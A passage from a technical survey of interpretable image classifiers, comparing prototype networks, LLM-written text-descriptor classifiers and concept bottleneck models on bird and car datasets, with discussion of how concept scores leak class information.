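ProtoPShare addresses the duplication by merging prototypes after training. It starts from a finished ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and looks for pairs that respond alike across the training photographs, whatever their distance in the embedding space:

similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σₓ (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

Here g(x, p) is the highest score of prototype p in photograph x. At each step, the procedure takes the most similar pairs of prototypes, deletes one from each pair and assigns the other to the deleted prototype's species. It adds the deleted prototype's weights to the remaining one's and briefly retrains the last layer. One remaining prototype replaced eighteen prototypes from seventeen species, all showing a belly brighter than the wings. This feature comes close to a labelled attribute, although the researchers supplied the description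 themselves.

Merging reduced the vocabulary to between 400 and 1,000 prototypes, depending on the network, but it also lowered accuracy. With 400 prototypes on ResNet-34, ProtoPShare identified 74.7% of the birds, compared with 72.6% for a ProtoPNet trained with only 400 prototypes from the start. Merging is therefore the better way to get a small vocabulary, though a full ProtoPNet is still several points more accurate than either of these models.

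A year later, largely the same team avoided most of this loss by letting species share prototypes from the start. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) describes ProtoPool, in which all 200 species draw on a common pool of 202 prototypes. Each species has up to ten slots. A slot starts with probability spread almost evenly over the pool, and training gradually concentrates it on a single prototype. A penalty discourages two slots of the same species from ending up with the same prototype.

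ProtoPool also changes the similarity score by subtracting a prototype's average score across the photograph from its highest score. A prototype that matches every patch about equally well, as one for foliage might, therefore contributes little.

On ResNet-34, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy with 202 prototypes, compared with 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with 1,655. Projecting its prototypes onto real patches changed its accuracy on birds by at most half a percentage point. This is reassuring because the theorem for ProtoPNet guarantees little. In ProtoPool, the Prothonotary and Wilson's Warblers share four prototypes for yellow feathers, and each has three of its own for details of the head and wings. In a dataset of cars, nine models share a prototype for a convex tailgate, including the Fiat 500 but mostly luxury cars.

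The shared prototypes show which species the model treats as alike and in which parts. ProtoPNet can't show this because each species has its own set of prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues took the names of the bird prototypes, such as "yellow feathers", from CUB's attribute annotations, not from the model.

### PIP-Net and the problem of mixed prototypes

A prototype that serves many species may look more like an attribute only because it covers several different things. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen with a toy example. In a set of cartoon pictures, one class contains every picture with a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet and its relatives learn by pulling patches of the same class towards the same prototypes, so they could learn a single prototype for both sun and dog. That prototype would classify the pictures well, but a person looking at its patches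 would not understand it.

PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it learns the classes. The training procedure makes two altered versions of each photograph, using changes that a person would regard as harmless. At every position in the grid, the network divides a probability of 1 among up to 768 prototypes. Training rewards it when corresponding patches of the two versions get the same prototype, preferably with a probability close to 1:

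L_A = −(1/HW) Σ log(z′ · z″)

H and W are the height and width of the grid, and z′ and z″ are the lists of probabilities for the same patch in the two versions. The network could satisfy the first term by assigning every patch to one prototype, so a second term requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of photographs. PIP-Net learns to identify species only after this pretraining, and it continues to refine the prototypes as it learns.

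The model scores each class by adding up the presence scores of its prototypes, each multiplied by a weight that cannot be negative. Presence scores range from 0 to 1 and are ideally close to 0 or 1. A model trained on CUB used 495 of the 768 possible prototypes, and on average only about four counted towards the predicted species. If a photograph contains none of the parts the model has learned, all scores stay near zero and the model can withhold a prediction. With a threshold that accepted 95% of bird photographs, the CUB model also accepted 1.1% of car photographs and 8.1% of pet photographs as birds.

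To find out whether a prototype stands for one thing, Nauta and colleagues took the ten patches that matched it best and calculated the fraction that contained the same annotated body part. They call this fraction purity. ResNet and ConvNeXt are two types of underlying network.

| Model | Prototypes | Species accuracy | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 79.2% | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7% | 0.43 |
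| ProtoPool | 202 | 85.5% | 0.36 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet | 731 | 82.0% | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 495 | 84.3% | 0.93 |

The accuracies aren't strictly comparable because the networks and their pretraining differ. ProtoPool's 85.5%, for example, comes from a network pretrained on a large collection of wildlife photographs. Among the first three models, purity falls as the vocabulary shrinks, so sharing alone seems to produce broader prototypes rather than clearer ones. PIP-Net's pretraining probably explains much of its advantage, but the choice of network clearly matters too.

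Purity is an imperfect test of whether a prototype behaves like an attribute, because it only counts body parts. Nauta and colleagues point out that a prototype for "anything bright blue" gets a low score even though it makes sense to people. They also mention prototypes for tree leaves and human skin, which are easy to understand but aren't parts of a bird. A person would want to know if the classifier used them as evidence for a species.

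PIP-Net also loosens the link between a prototype and a stored image part. It has no projection step, and each prototype is a channel of the network. The user sees the ten patches that activate the channel most and has to work out what they have in common. Such a prototype resembles a learned cluster, except that the model uses it directly for the prediction.

### Part prototypes in 2025 and 2026

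Prototype networks still follow ProtoPNet's outline. *Beyond L₂* (2026) defines them by the same steps. They embed image patches, find the highest similarity for each prototype, and pass these similarities to a linear layer. Some of the old complaints also persist. Zhu, Fan and colleagues object in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) that prototypes usually focus on repetitive and redundant concepts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users of PIP-Net frequently encounter prototypes "that lack conceptual clarity".

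PCMNet, a model that Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues presented in *Beyond Patches* at a 2026 conference, tries to fix this by separating the part from its variations. In their terms, a car's light is a part-prototype, and "rectangular" or "circular" is a concept. The method has three steps:

1. The network learns to divide each image into a few regions of flexible size, such as a bird's head and wings, using only class labels. A training term keeps the embeddings of a part close to a common centre and the centres of different parts well apart.
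2. Within each class, a clustering algorithm groups the embeddings of each part. The centre of a group is a concept.
3. For a new image, the model measures how similar each part is to the concepts for that part, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class from the results.

On CUB, PCMNet identified 85.1% of the birds, while PIP-Net identified 82.0% and ProtoPNet 81.5% in the same comparison. Alehdaghi and colleagues also removed the most important concepts and measured how much accuracy fell. Removing one concept lowered PCMNet's accuracy by 54 percentage points and PIP-Net's by about 9. They regard the larger drop as a sign that the explanation is faithful to the model. It also means that many of PCMNet's predictions depend on a single concept, so a mistake in that concept would be serious.

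PCMNet's vocabulary is still large after grouping, with 3,092 concepts for 196 car models, or about sixteen per model, because it clusters each class separately. Merging similar concepts across classes reduced accuracy from 90.2% to 86.2% with 1,657 concepts and to 74.7% with 454. The final layer also receives features from outside the recognised parts, so some evidence reaches it without passing through the concepts, much as in a post-hoc bottleneck with a second layer. None of the three steps names the concepts, so descriptions such as "shiny metal grille" in the paper's example presumably come from people who looked at the regions.

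Other recent work has returned to prototypes that each belong to one class. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a model with one prototype for each combination of species and body part, including the red shoulder patch of the red-winged blackbird. The model encodes each part in isolation, so nothing else in the image can contribute to a match. In most networks, the embedding of a patch can also depend on pixels far outside it, so the box in the explanation may not contain everything that produced the match. Pach and colleagues list this misalignment among the remaining problems of prototype models. *Keeping Parts Honest* also reports the five training parts nearest to each prototype, and 99.2% of these came from the prototype's own species. This confirms that the prototypes are distinctive, whereas a general attribute like "yellow belly" would be expected to match parts from several species.

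Prototypes no longer require a purpose-built model. *OPAL* (2026) mentions two methods that extract them from a trained classifier without changing its predictions. One uses non-negative matrix factorization to break the classifier's last layer into part prototypes, and the other transforms the network's final channels.

### Where two patches match, and in what respect

A prototype explanation shows the user which training example a part of the new image resembles, where that part is and how much the resemblance contributed to the classification. As with the blackbird's shoulder patch, the user still has to guess whether the two are alike in colour, shape or texture, because the similarity score combines all three in a single number. People are likely to guess wrong, since they tend to go by shape, while neural networks tend to rely on texture and colour, according to earlier findings cited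 by Pach and colleagues.

PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% when the hues of CUB photographs were randomly shifted while their brightness was preserved. Users could not have told from the model's patches that colour was so important.

LucidPPN processes colour separately from shape and texture. One branch of the network processes the photograph in greyscale, and the other processes only the colour of each pixel in a much smaller version. For every part, each branch produces a map of similarity scores, and the model multiplies the two maps. The user can then see, for example, that a bird's head matches a prototype in shape and texture but has the wrong colour.

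LucidPPN identified 81.5% of the birds, and the same shift in hue lowered its accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The grey branch alone reached 80.4% in a related test, so most of these birds can be identified without colour, and PIP-Net's dependence on colour came from the network rather than the task.

Separating out colour lowers accuracy. A version with a single branch and the same guidance about body parts scored higher, at 86.6%. LucidPPN also cannot separate shape from texture, and Pach and colleagues know of no general method that separates all such features. They suggest that describing in text what the prototypes show could make them easier to interpret.

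## Concepts as text descriptions of a class

Other researchers start with words rather than adding them to prototypes. Their concepts are descriptors, which are short phrases such as "long, thin beak" for hummingbirds.

### Classification by description

*Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (Menon and Vondrick, 2022) introduced a version that combines two existing models and requires no training. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, generates the descriptors, and CLIP compares them with the photograph.

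The prompt to GPT-3 contains the question "What are useful features for distinguishing a {category name} in a photo?" and the opening of an answer, which repeats the category name and ends in a hyphen so that GPT-3 usually continues with a bulleted list. Adding one or two finished examples, such as a list for lemurs, makes the format more reliable. GPT-3 receives no photographs, so its descriptors come from what people have written about the category.

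When CLIP scores a descriptor, the text again includes the class name, as in "lion, which has tawny or golden fur". Menon and Vondrick include the name because many descriptors are relative. For example, a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail".

The score of class c for image x is the mean over the class's descriptors:

s(c, x) = (1/|D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x)

Here D(c) is the list of descriptors for class c, |D(c)| is its length, and φ(d, x) is the similarity between descriptor d and image x. Taking the mean allows lists of different lengths. A feature hidden in the photograph lowers the score but doesn't rule out the class.

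Menon and Vondrick's project page of the same title (2023) gives scores for several dishes. The scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

| Dish | Descriptors (abridged) and scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ceviche | onions, peppers and cilantro 28.7; seafood dish 28.5; avocado, lime or chili garnish 28.2; fish, shrimp or squid 28.0; citrus marinade 27.6 | 28.2 |
| Cannoli | chocolate chips 27.6; Italian pastry 25.4; tube-shaped shell 25.0; sweetened ricotta filling 25.0; fried dough 24.7 | 25.5 |
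| Bibimbap | kimchi on the side 25.2; vegetable, meat or egg topping 24.5; red chili pepper paste 21.6; bowl of rice 21.6 | 23.2 |

The average score for ceviche is (28.7 + 28.5 + 28.2 + 28.0 + 27.6) / 5 = 28.2. If these were three candidate classes for one photograph, the model would choose ceviche, and the individual scores would be the explanation.

The individual scores are less informative than they look. The citrus marinade descriptor scores only 1.1 points below the best ceviche descriptor, although marinating isn't visible in a photo. One possible reason is that all five texts CLIP scored contain the word "ceviche". Other researchers have tested this explanation by swapping descriptors and removing class names.

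Menon and Vondrick compared nine versions of CLIP with and without descriptors. On ImageNet, descriptors raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points, and one of the strongest versions went from 73.0% to 76.2%. On CUB, the gain was 0.4 to 2.1 points, and the same version went from 63.4% to 65.3%. They suspect that GPT-3's descriptors for birds aren't specialised enough.

The baseline is CLIP with the class name alone, without the 80 sentence templates that OpenAI wrote by hand for ImageNet. Some of the gain on ImageNet may therefore come from using several sentences per class, regardless of their content.

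*What does a platypus look like?* (2022), which appeared at about the same time, also replaces such templates with text from a language model, using general requests like "Describe what a {} looks like". It combines the resulting sentences into one embedding per class. Menon and Vondrick argue that their own method is easier to interpret because it keeps a separate score for each descriptor. Mathematically, the two are close. If u is the image embedding and v₁ to vₙ are the text embeddings, all of length 1, then

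(1/n) Σ (u · vᵢ) = u · ((1/n) Σ vᵢ)

The mean of the similarities equals the dot product with the mean embedding, so the two methods compute the same class score from the same sentences, apart from a scaling factor for each class. Menon and Vondrick's method differs mainly in that its texts are short, separate features that a person can check one at a time.

### Text as the name of a bottleneck score

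A plain mean of the descriptor scores gives "chocolate chips" and "tube-shaped shell" equal weight as evidence for cannoli. A model can learn from training photographs which descriptors to weight more heavily, and this is how text descriptions came to be used in concept bottleneck models.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built a model called LaBo in four steps:

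1. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class. A smaller language model splits them into short phrases, and a text search removes the class name.
2. A selection procedure keeps 50 phrases per class by default, which makes 10,000 for the 200 species in CUB.
3. CLIP scores the image against every phrase, using the dot product of the two embeddings.
4. A linear layer learns how much each phrase counts towards each class. The starting weights favour the class for which GPT-3 wrote the phrase.

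The selection in the second step looks for phrases that distinguish the class and that don't repeat one another. For class y, it tries to maximise

F(C) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max cos(c₁, c₂)

The first sum runs over the selected phrases c in the set C. The second adds up the similarity between each candidate phrase c₁ and the selected phrase c₂ closest to it, so it is high when the selection covers the full range of candidates. The numbers α and β set the balance between the two sums.

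To compute D(c), the procedure averages the similarity between the phrase and each class's training images, then turns these averages into shares p that add up to 1. D(c) is the sum of p log p over all classes. A phrase that matched only one species would get 0, the maximum. A phrase that matched two species equally would get −0.69, and one that matched all 200 equally would get −5.3.

Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with an earlier model that learned weights for human-written descriptions and with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings without using concepts. The table shows accuracy on CUB.

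| Training photographs per species | LaBo | Linear probe | Human-written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.1% | 28.4% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 55.4% | 33.2% |
| All | 71.8% | 75.5% | 52.6% |

GPT-3's knowledge partly makes up for the missing images when there is only one photograph per species, but the linear probe is ahead by almost four points when all the photographs are used. The choice of phrases also matters less as the training data grows. Averaged over eleven datasets with full training, phrases picked at random from each class's candidates gave 85.1% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the selected phrases.

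Some of the highest-weighted phrases don't describe appearance. One of the top three for the arctic tern was "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", and one of the top three for the Barberton daisy was "named after the city of barberton".

Yang and colleagues also asked online workers to judge the five highest-weighted phrases for a sample of classes. Averaged over the eleven datasets, the workers said that a phrase described 24% of the images of its class, and only 14% of the ten images that CLIP scored highest for that phrase. Low-resolution images in two of the datasets partly explain these low figures, but the second is hard to reconcile with the idea that the phrase describes what CLIP detected.

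LaBo needs CLIP to process every image. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) starts from any trained image network and uses CLIP only to guide training. For CUB, GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognising each species. Filters then delete phrases that are longer than 30 characters, that are too similar to a class name or to another phrase, or that no training image matches well.

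Next, a new layer learns one unit per remaining phrase. Training adjusts each unit until its outputs across the training photographs resemble CLIP's similarities for the phrase:

sim(q, p) = Σ qᵢ³pᵢ³ / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

Here qᵢ is the unit's output for photograph i and pᵢ is CLIP's similarity score for the same photograph, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Cubing these values gives the strongest matches the most weight, since 3 becomes 27 but 1 stays at 1. The procedure discards any unit whose similarity to CLIP is below 0.45 on held-out images. It then trains a sparse linear layer to predict the class, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

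On CUB, this model reached 74.3% accuracy with 211 concepts. The original network reached 76.7%, and a version with an equally sparse last layer but no concepts reached 76.0%, so using concepts lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most to the score, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also raised it.

In both models, the last layer receives no text, only soft scores with labels such as "a red head", which come from CLIP or from units trained to imitate CLIP. Leakage is therefore possible, as in Koh and colleagues' joint and sequential bottlenecks, but their training at least included a record of which species have which attributes. These two models have no such record unless the dataset happens to include attribute labels.

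### One vocabulary per class or one for all

In Menon and Vondrick's method, each descriptor belongs to one class. If GPT-3 lists "black wings" for both crows and blackbirds, CLIP scores two different texts, because each includes the species name, and may give the same wings two different scores. In Oikarinen and colleagues' model, all classes share one set of descriptions, as in a table of attributes. "Black wings" gets a single score that counts for or against each species, so it is easier to see why the model preferred one bird to another.

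LaBo is a mixed case. It selects phrases separately for each class, but its linear layer can use any phrase for any class.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that separate vocabularies for each class repeat the same features many times, while a single vocabulary shared by all classes lets irrelevant concepts affect a prediction. In their model, related classes share some concepts, and each class also has a few of its own.

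GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, writes the concepts after seeing a few varied photographs of each class. The procedure then merges concepts whose CLIP similarities to the training images follow nearly the same pattern, and assigns the merged concept to all their classes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, airplanes and birds shared "two wings", deer and horses shared "hooves", and only birds had "a beak". ProtoPShare used the same kind of test to merge image parts.

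Zhao and colleagues tested the three approaches on the same CLIP image network. The averages cover eleven datasets.

| Model | Vocabulary | Concepts, average | Accuracy, average | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | Per class | 7,900 | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Label-free bottleneck | Shared | 718 | 72.9% | 58.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Partially shared | 545 | 78.3% | 70.1% |

These models differ in more than sharing, since GPT-4o is newer than GPT-3 and was given photographs. But when Zhao and colleagues changed only the sharing within their own model, partial sharing still gave the best results.

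A smaller vocabulary can also make an explanation more complete. In one example, LaBo's five most important phrases contributed about 0.05 to a score of roughly 4.2, and thousands of others, too many for anyone to read, supplied the rest. In the partially shared model, the top five concepts accounted for nearly the whole score.

The partially shared model trains its concept layer on hard labels that depend on the image's class. An image gets a 1 for a concept only if its CLIP similarity to the concept is high enough and the concept is on the list for its class. If GPT-4o didn't mention a brown back for a species, photographs of that species get a 0 for "brown back" even when a brown back is visible, unless merging has added the concept to the species' list. CUB's usual attribute labels have a similar problem.

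The vocabulary can also be organised by level of generality. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends Oikarinen and colleagues' method with two vocabularies, one for broad categories such as "dog" and one for specific classes such as "border collie". Each has its own classifier, and a training penalty discourages contradictory answers, such as classifying the same animal as a cat and a golden retriever. The explanation can then begin with features that identify the animal as a bird and continue with those that identify it as a chickadee.

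### PEEB: twelve body parts and twelve phrases

The models described so far compare each phrase with the whole image, so a match for "red crest" could come from a red flower in the background. *PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each phrase with one part of the bird.

They reduced CUB's 15 body parts to 12 by merging left and right versions, such as the two wings. For each species, GPT-4 then wrote one short phrase per part. Its description of a cardinal includes a "stout, conical, and orange" beak, a "distinctive red crest" and wings that are "red with black and white accents". The wing description is wrong, because Northern Cardinals don't have white on their wings. The species name appears in the request to GPT-4 but not in the phrases that the classifier receives.

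PEEB builds on OWL-ViT, a network that finds objects and parts in an image from their names. Classification takes three steps:

1. For each of the 12 part names, such as "beak", the model selects the image patch whose embedding fits the name best.
2. A small network converts the selected embeddings so that they can be compared with text embeddings. Another uses the same selected embeddings to draw a box around each part.
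3. For each species, the model takes the dot product between each part and the species' phrase for that part, and adds up the results.

The class score is

s(c, x) = v₁ · t₁ + v₂ · t₂ + … + v₁₂ · t₁₂

where v₁ to v₁₂ are the converted embeddings of the bird's parts and t₁ to t₁₂ are the embeddings of the species' 12 phrases. The explanation consists of 12 boxes, each with a phrase and a number, and the numbers add up to the class score. It looks like a ProtoPNet explanation with a phrase in place of the training patch.

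Unlike Menon and Vondrick's classifier, PEEB needs a great deal of training. Pham and colleagues assembled Bird-11K, which has about 294,500 usable photographs of 10,811 species, to teach it which phrases go with which parts. The table shows accuracy on CUB after different kinds of training.

| Training | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55% |
| Bird-11K without any CUB species | 17.9% |
| Bird-11K without the test photographs | 64.3% |
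| CUB only | 77.8% |
| Bird-11K, then CUB | 86.7% |
| Bird-11K, then CUB, with a higher-resolution network | 88.8% |

Random guessing would give 0.5%. PEEB's accuracy of 88.8% is higher than the figures Pham and colleagues list for ProtoPNet (84.0%) and a later prototype model with adjustable parts (86.4%), and slightly below the 90.1% of a standard classifier. However, PEEB had trained on Bird-11K, unlike the prototype models. When its only training after OWL-ViT's general training was on CUB, it was less accurate than both of them. PEEB's lead is therefore probably due more to the extra bird photographs than to its use of text.

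### Why some researchers prefer text

Since accuracy gives no clear reason to choose text, the case for it depends mostly on what people can do with a phrase.

People can read a text description. Menon and Vondrick call their descriptors "text prototypes" and consider them easy for both experts and laypeople to interpret. Yang and colleagues complain that models based on image prototypes obscure what an image region means. Xie and colleagues object that these models give no explanation in words, and Pham and colleagues argue that users can't interpret an image prototype directly.

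A phrase is only useful to a reader if the model has learned the same meaning for it as the reader has. Menon and Vondrick found that "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" matched stock photos of jaguars better than photos of stocky jaguars. In PEEB's training data, GPT-4 had described the bellies of several birds as "soft, creamy white", although one was blue, another cinnamon and a third yellow. Pham and colleagues conclude that PEEB learned a different meaning for "creamy white" from the usual one.

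Someone who prefers prototypes could answer that a patch can't mislead in this way, because it is presented only as a piece of a photograph. Words may also be inadequate. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that telling two snake species apart may require fine patterns that are hard to put into words. A picture is most useful for such patterns. Someone who prefers labelled attributes could more easily reply that attributes are words too, and come with annotations to check the scores against.

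Text descriptions also save labour, which is their main attraction for Yang and colleagues and for Oikarinen and colleagues. A language model can replace human annotators only if it can describe the class from its name and the vision-language model can recognise the features it lists. When asked about "Vespa", GPT-3 described a wasp, which is the word's meaning in Italian, but the ImageNet class contains scooters. For jackfruit, it included taste and smell, which an image can't show. Pham and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptors for 20 CUB species and found factual errors in 45% of the descriptors, including at least one for every species.

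Later prompts are stricter. The one in *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) asks for features that each describe a single visible aspect, and forbids the class name and vague words such as "distinctive". These instructions should remove descriptions of taste and smell, but they can't prevent the language model from stating the wrong belly colour as fact.

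Neither text descriptions nor prototypes need concept labels, so avoiding them is an advantage only over labelled attributes. That advantage has shrunk since De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to do the annotation cheaply. Where good labels already exist, as in some medical datasets, Oikarinen and colleagues themselves recommend a method that learns from them.

Menon and Vondrick, like Pham and colleagues, also value text because people can edit it. Anyone who can write can change a descriptor, but nobody can sensibly rewrite the hundreds of numbers in a prototype. An edit is useful only if the score responds to the new words as the editor intended, which is doubtful for a model that has learned its own meaning of "creamy white". People can also intervene in the other kinds of model, by correcting an attribute score for a particular image or removing a misleading prototype from the final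 sum.

The most distinctive argument for text descriptions is that they can help with classes that have no training photographs. Menon and Vondrick added two classes to ImageNet that became widely known only after CLIP's training: the word game Wordle and the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. With GPT-3's descriptors, CLIP retrieved all the new images of both among its top ten matches. With the names alone, it found no Wordle images and only one of the ship, whose name was legible on the hull in that image. The test used only five added images per class, and the two subjects look quite unlike most other ImageNet classes.

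Telling a new bird species from its relatives is harder. PEEB scored 17.9% when its training included no CUB species, which is much better than guessing among 200 species but far too low for useful identification. It can recognise a new species only to the extent that the species' parts resemble parts and phrases it has already learned. In their usual form, LaBo and the label-free bottleneck can't recognise a new class from text alone, since they need photographs to learn its weights.

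A prototype model offers no good way to add a species without photographs, because there are no patches to store. Labelled attributes work better, since a person can describe a new species by filling in a row of the attribute table. Menon and Vondrick cite earlier systems that recognise unseen classes this way. Pham and colleagues argue that describing a species with 12 phrases takes less work than with 312 attributes, and that attribute-based models usually need retraining as well.

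In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) prefer text for a different reason. Words are discrete, so they leave less room for leakage than soft scores do. This argument applies only if the classifier receives the words themselves. Menon and Vondrick's method, LaBo, the label-free bottleneck and PEEB lack this advantage because they all convert their phrases into soft similarities before making a prediction. Hard attribute labels offer a similar protection, as Cagliyan and colleagues recognise, but they usually reduce accuracy.

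### The class description and the photograph

A text description can explain a model's criteria for a class clearly. A reader of PEEB's 12 phrases for the cardinal knows what the model is supposed to detect and can check each phrase against a field guide. This is harder with a prototype or a column of learned weights.

For a particular photograph, however, the explanation adds only the scores, which don't establish whether a feature is present. No threshold separates a ceviche that shows signs of a citrus marinade from one that doesn't, and a descriptor may score highest merely because the others fit even worse.

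PEEB's boxes narrow the question to a part of the image but don't answer it. The model selects a patch for each of the 12 parts, even those out of view, and Pham and colleagues warn that a hidden part can still add to the score. When they compared the boxes with CUB's part annotations, about two thirds of the boxes for the nape (the back of the neck) missed the annotated point. The proportion was similar whether or not the model had identified the bird correctly.

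Cagliyan and colleagues describe the photograph instead of the class. For most of their datasets, including CUB, a small vision-language model writes five captions for each image, and a program replaces class names and group names with a neutral term such as "the object". A text classifier then predicts the class from the captions alone. To find out which phrases affected the prediction, the researchers delete a phrase and measure how far the class score falls. The user can check a detail in the caption, such as a red crest, against the photograph.

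Cagliyan and colleagues call this design free of leakage by construction, since the classifier receives no pixels. But a captioning model that recognises a cardinal could write "red crest" because cardinals have one, even if the crest is out of view. Removing the word "cardinal" afterwards would still leave "red crest" in the caption, a detail inferred from the class.

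## Whether a concept score means what its label says

A caption that mentions a crest hidden from the camera reveals the species without describing what the picture shows. Numerical concept scores can do the same, but it is harder to notice.

Suppose two photographs show birds of different species, neither of which has black wings. The model's score for "black wings" is 0.10 for the first bird and 0.20 for the second. A reader would conclude that both birds lack black wings, and as hard labels both scores become 0. The final step of the model, however, receives the unrounded numbers. If it has learned

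score of species B − score of species A = 20c − 3

where c is the score for "black wings", the difference is −1 for the first bird and +1 for the second. The model tells the two species apart by an attribute that neither of them has.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates leakage with a simple example that uses two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these attributes can't separate them. But if training pushes the "fur" score slightly above the "tail" score for cats and slightly below it for dogs, the final step can tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores. Joint training encourages this because the shift greatly lowers the class error while barely raising the concept error.

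The explanation a bottleneck offers is complete only if the image affects the prediction through the concepts alone. Havasi and colleagues write the matching condition on the data as

I(y; x | c) = 0

where x is the image, c the true concepts and y the class. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The condition holds if the picture reveals nothing more about the species to someone who already has the full list of attributes. When it fails, accurate concept scores are not enough to identify every class, and training rewards a model for packing the missing information into them. Leakage can also occur when the condition holds, as it does for the usual CUB labels, where each species has its own row of attributes.

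### Two measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues proposed measures in 2025 that compare a model's score ĉ with the true label c. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, give them as

- task leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))
- inter-concept leakage of i and j = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)))

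H is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity before any evidence is seen. Task leakage is zero if the score for "black wings" carries no more information about the species than the true label does. Inter-concept leakage is zero if the scores for "black wings" and "white belly" are no more closely related than the attributes themselves. Both measures require true labels. They are also computed on one score or one pair at a time, so they can miss leaked information that is spread over many scores.

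### Digits, random concepts and knees

A concept score can carry information that its label doesn't describe. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even through two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always no, and a model using the concepts as intended could only guess. The network still got 69% right using soft scores, which are graded values rather than yes-or-no answers.

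Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept detector first and frozen it, so it was not trained to encode whether a digit was odd or even. They explain geometrically why its scores still carried this information. A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, and this distance differs from one digit to another. The "is a 4" scores correlated with the images' positions along the direction in which they varied most (−0.72), and that position alone is enough to predict odd or even 86% of the time.

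Even concepts with no meaning can leak information. In a second test, the team drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and used the side each image fell on as a yes-or-no concept. With ten such concepts, accuracy on odd versus even was 73.3% with hard labels and 82.7% with soft scores. With a hundred, it was 78.3% and 92.4%. Soft scores leaked more for every number of concepts tested, but accuracy with hard labels was also well above the 50% expected from guessing.

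One proposed remedy is to give the model extra, unnamed units to represent information that the named concepts leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the class was "yes" if at least two concepts were "yes". Knowing only two of the concepts allows at most 75% accuracy, because the third decides the class whenever the two disagree. A jointly trained model with units for only two concepts exceeded 90%, so its two scores must have contained information about the third. Adding an extra unit didn't fix this, because the unit didn't consistently represent the missing concept. Forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated didn't prevent this leakage either, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

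*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same pattern on other artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the class. Accuracy was still high with soft labels but fell to about 50% with hard labels.

The effect also appears with real x-rays. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used Koh and colleagues' knee data to train single-concept models for each feature on the radiologists' list. Predictors given the true value of the one feature had errors of 0.59 to 0.80 grade points. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that a joint model achieves with all ten features. A score labelled "bone spurs", for example, therefore carried information about the grade beyond what the true value for bone spurs provides. Independent training kept the errors near those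 of the true features, at 0.58 to 0.79.

### Hard labels and a side channel

If fine gradations in the scores cause the problem, removing them should fix it. Havasi and colleagues trained the final step on the annotators' 0s and 1s. At test time, their model draws 200 lists of 0s and 1s according to the predicted probabilities, classifies each list, and averages the results. The average still varies with the probabilities, but the final step learned only from the annotators' labels, so it had no opportunity to learn a code based on gradations in the scores.

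Hard labels usually lower accuracy, and Havasi and colleagues attribute part of the loss to bottlenecks predicting each concept separately. Such a model can't represent that fur and scales exclude each other. Their improved version predicts the concepts one after another, using earlier predictions as additional input. The table gives results on CUB, and its last column is the share of photographs for which all 112 attributes were correct.

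| Model | Species accuracy | All attributes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, one after another | 81.7% | 81.4% |

With little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), the joint model almost never got all 112 attributes right but still identified 82% of the birds. All-or-nothing scoring is harsh, however, because even a model that got each attribute right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 112 right for only 3% of photographs.

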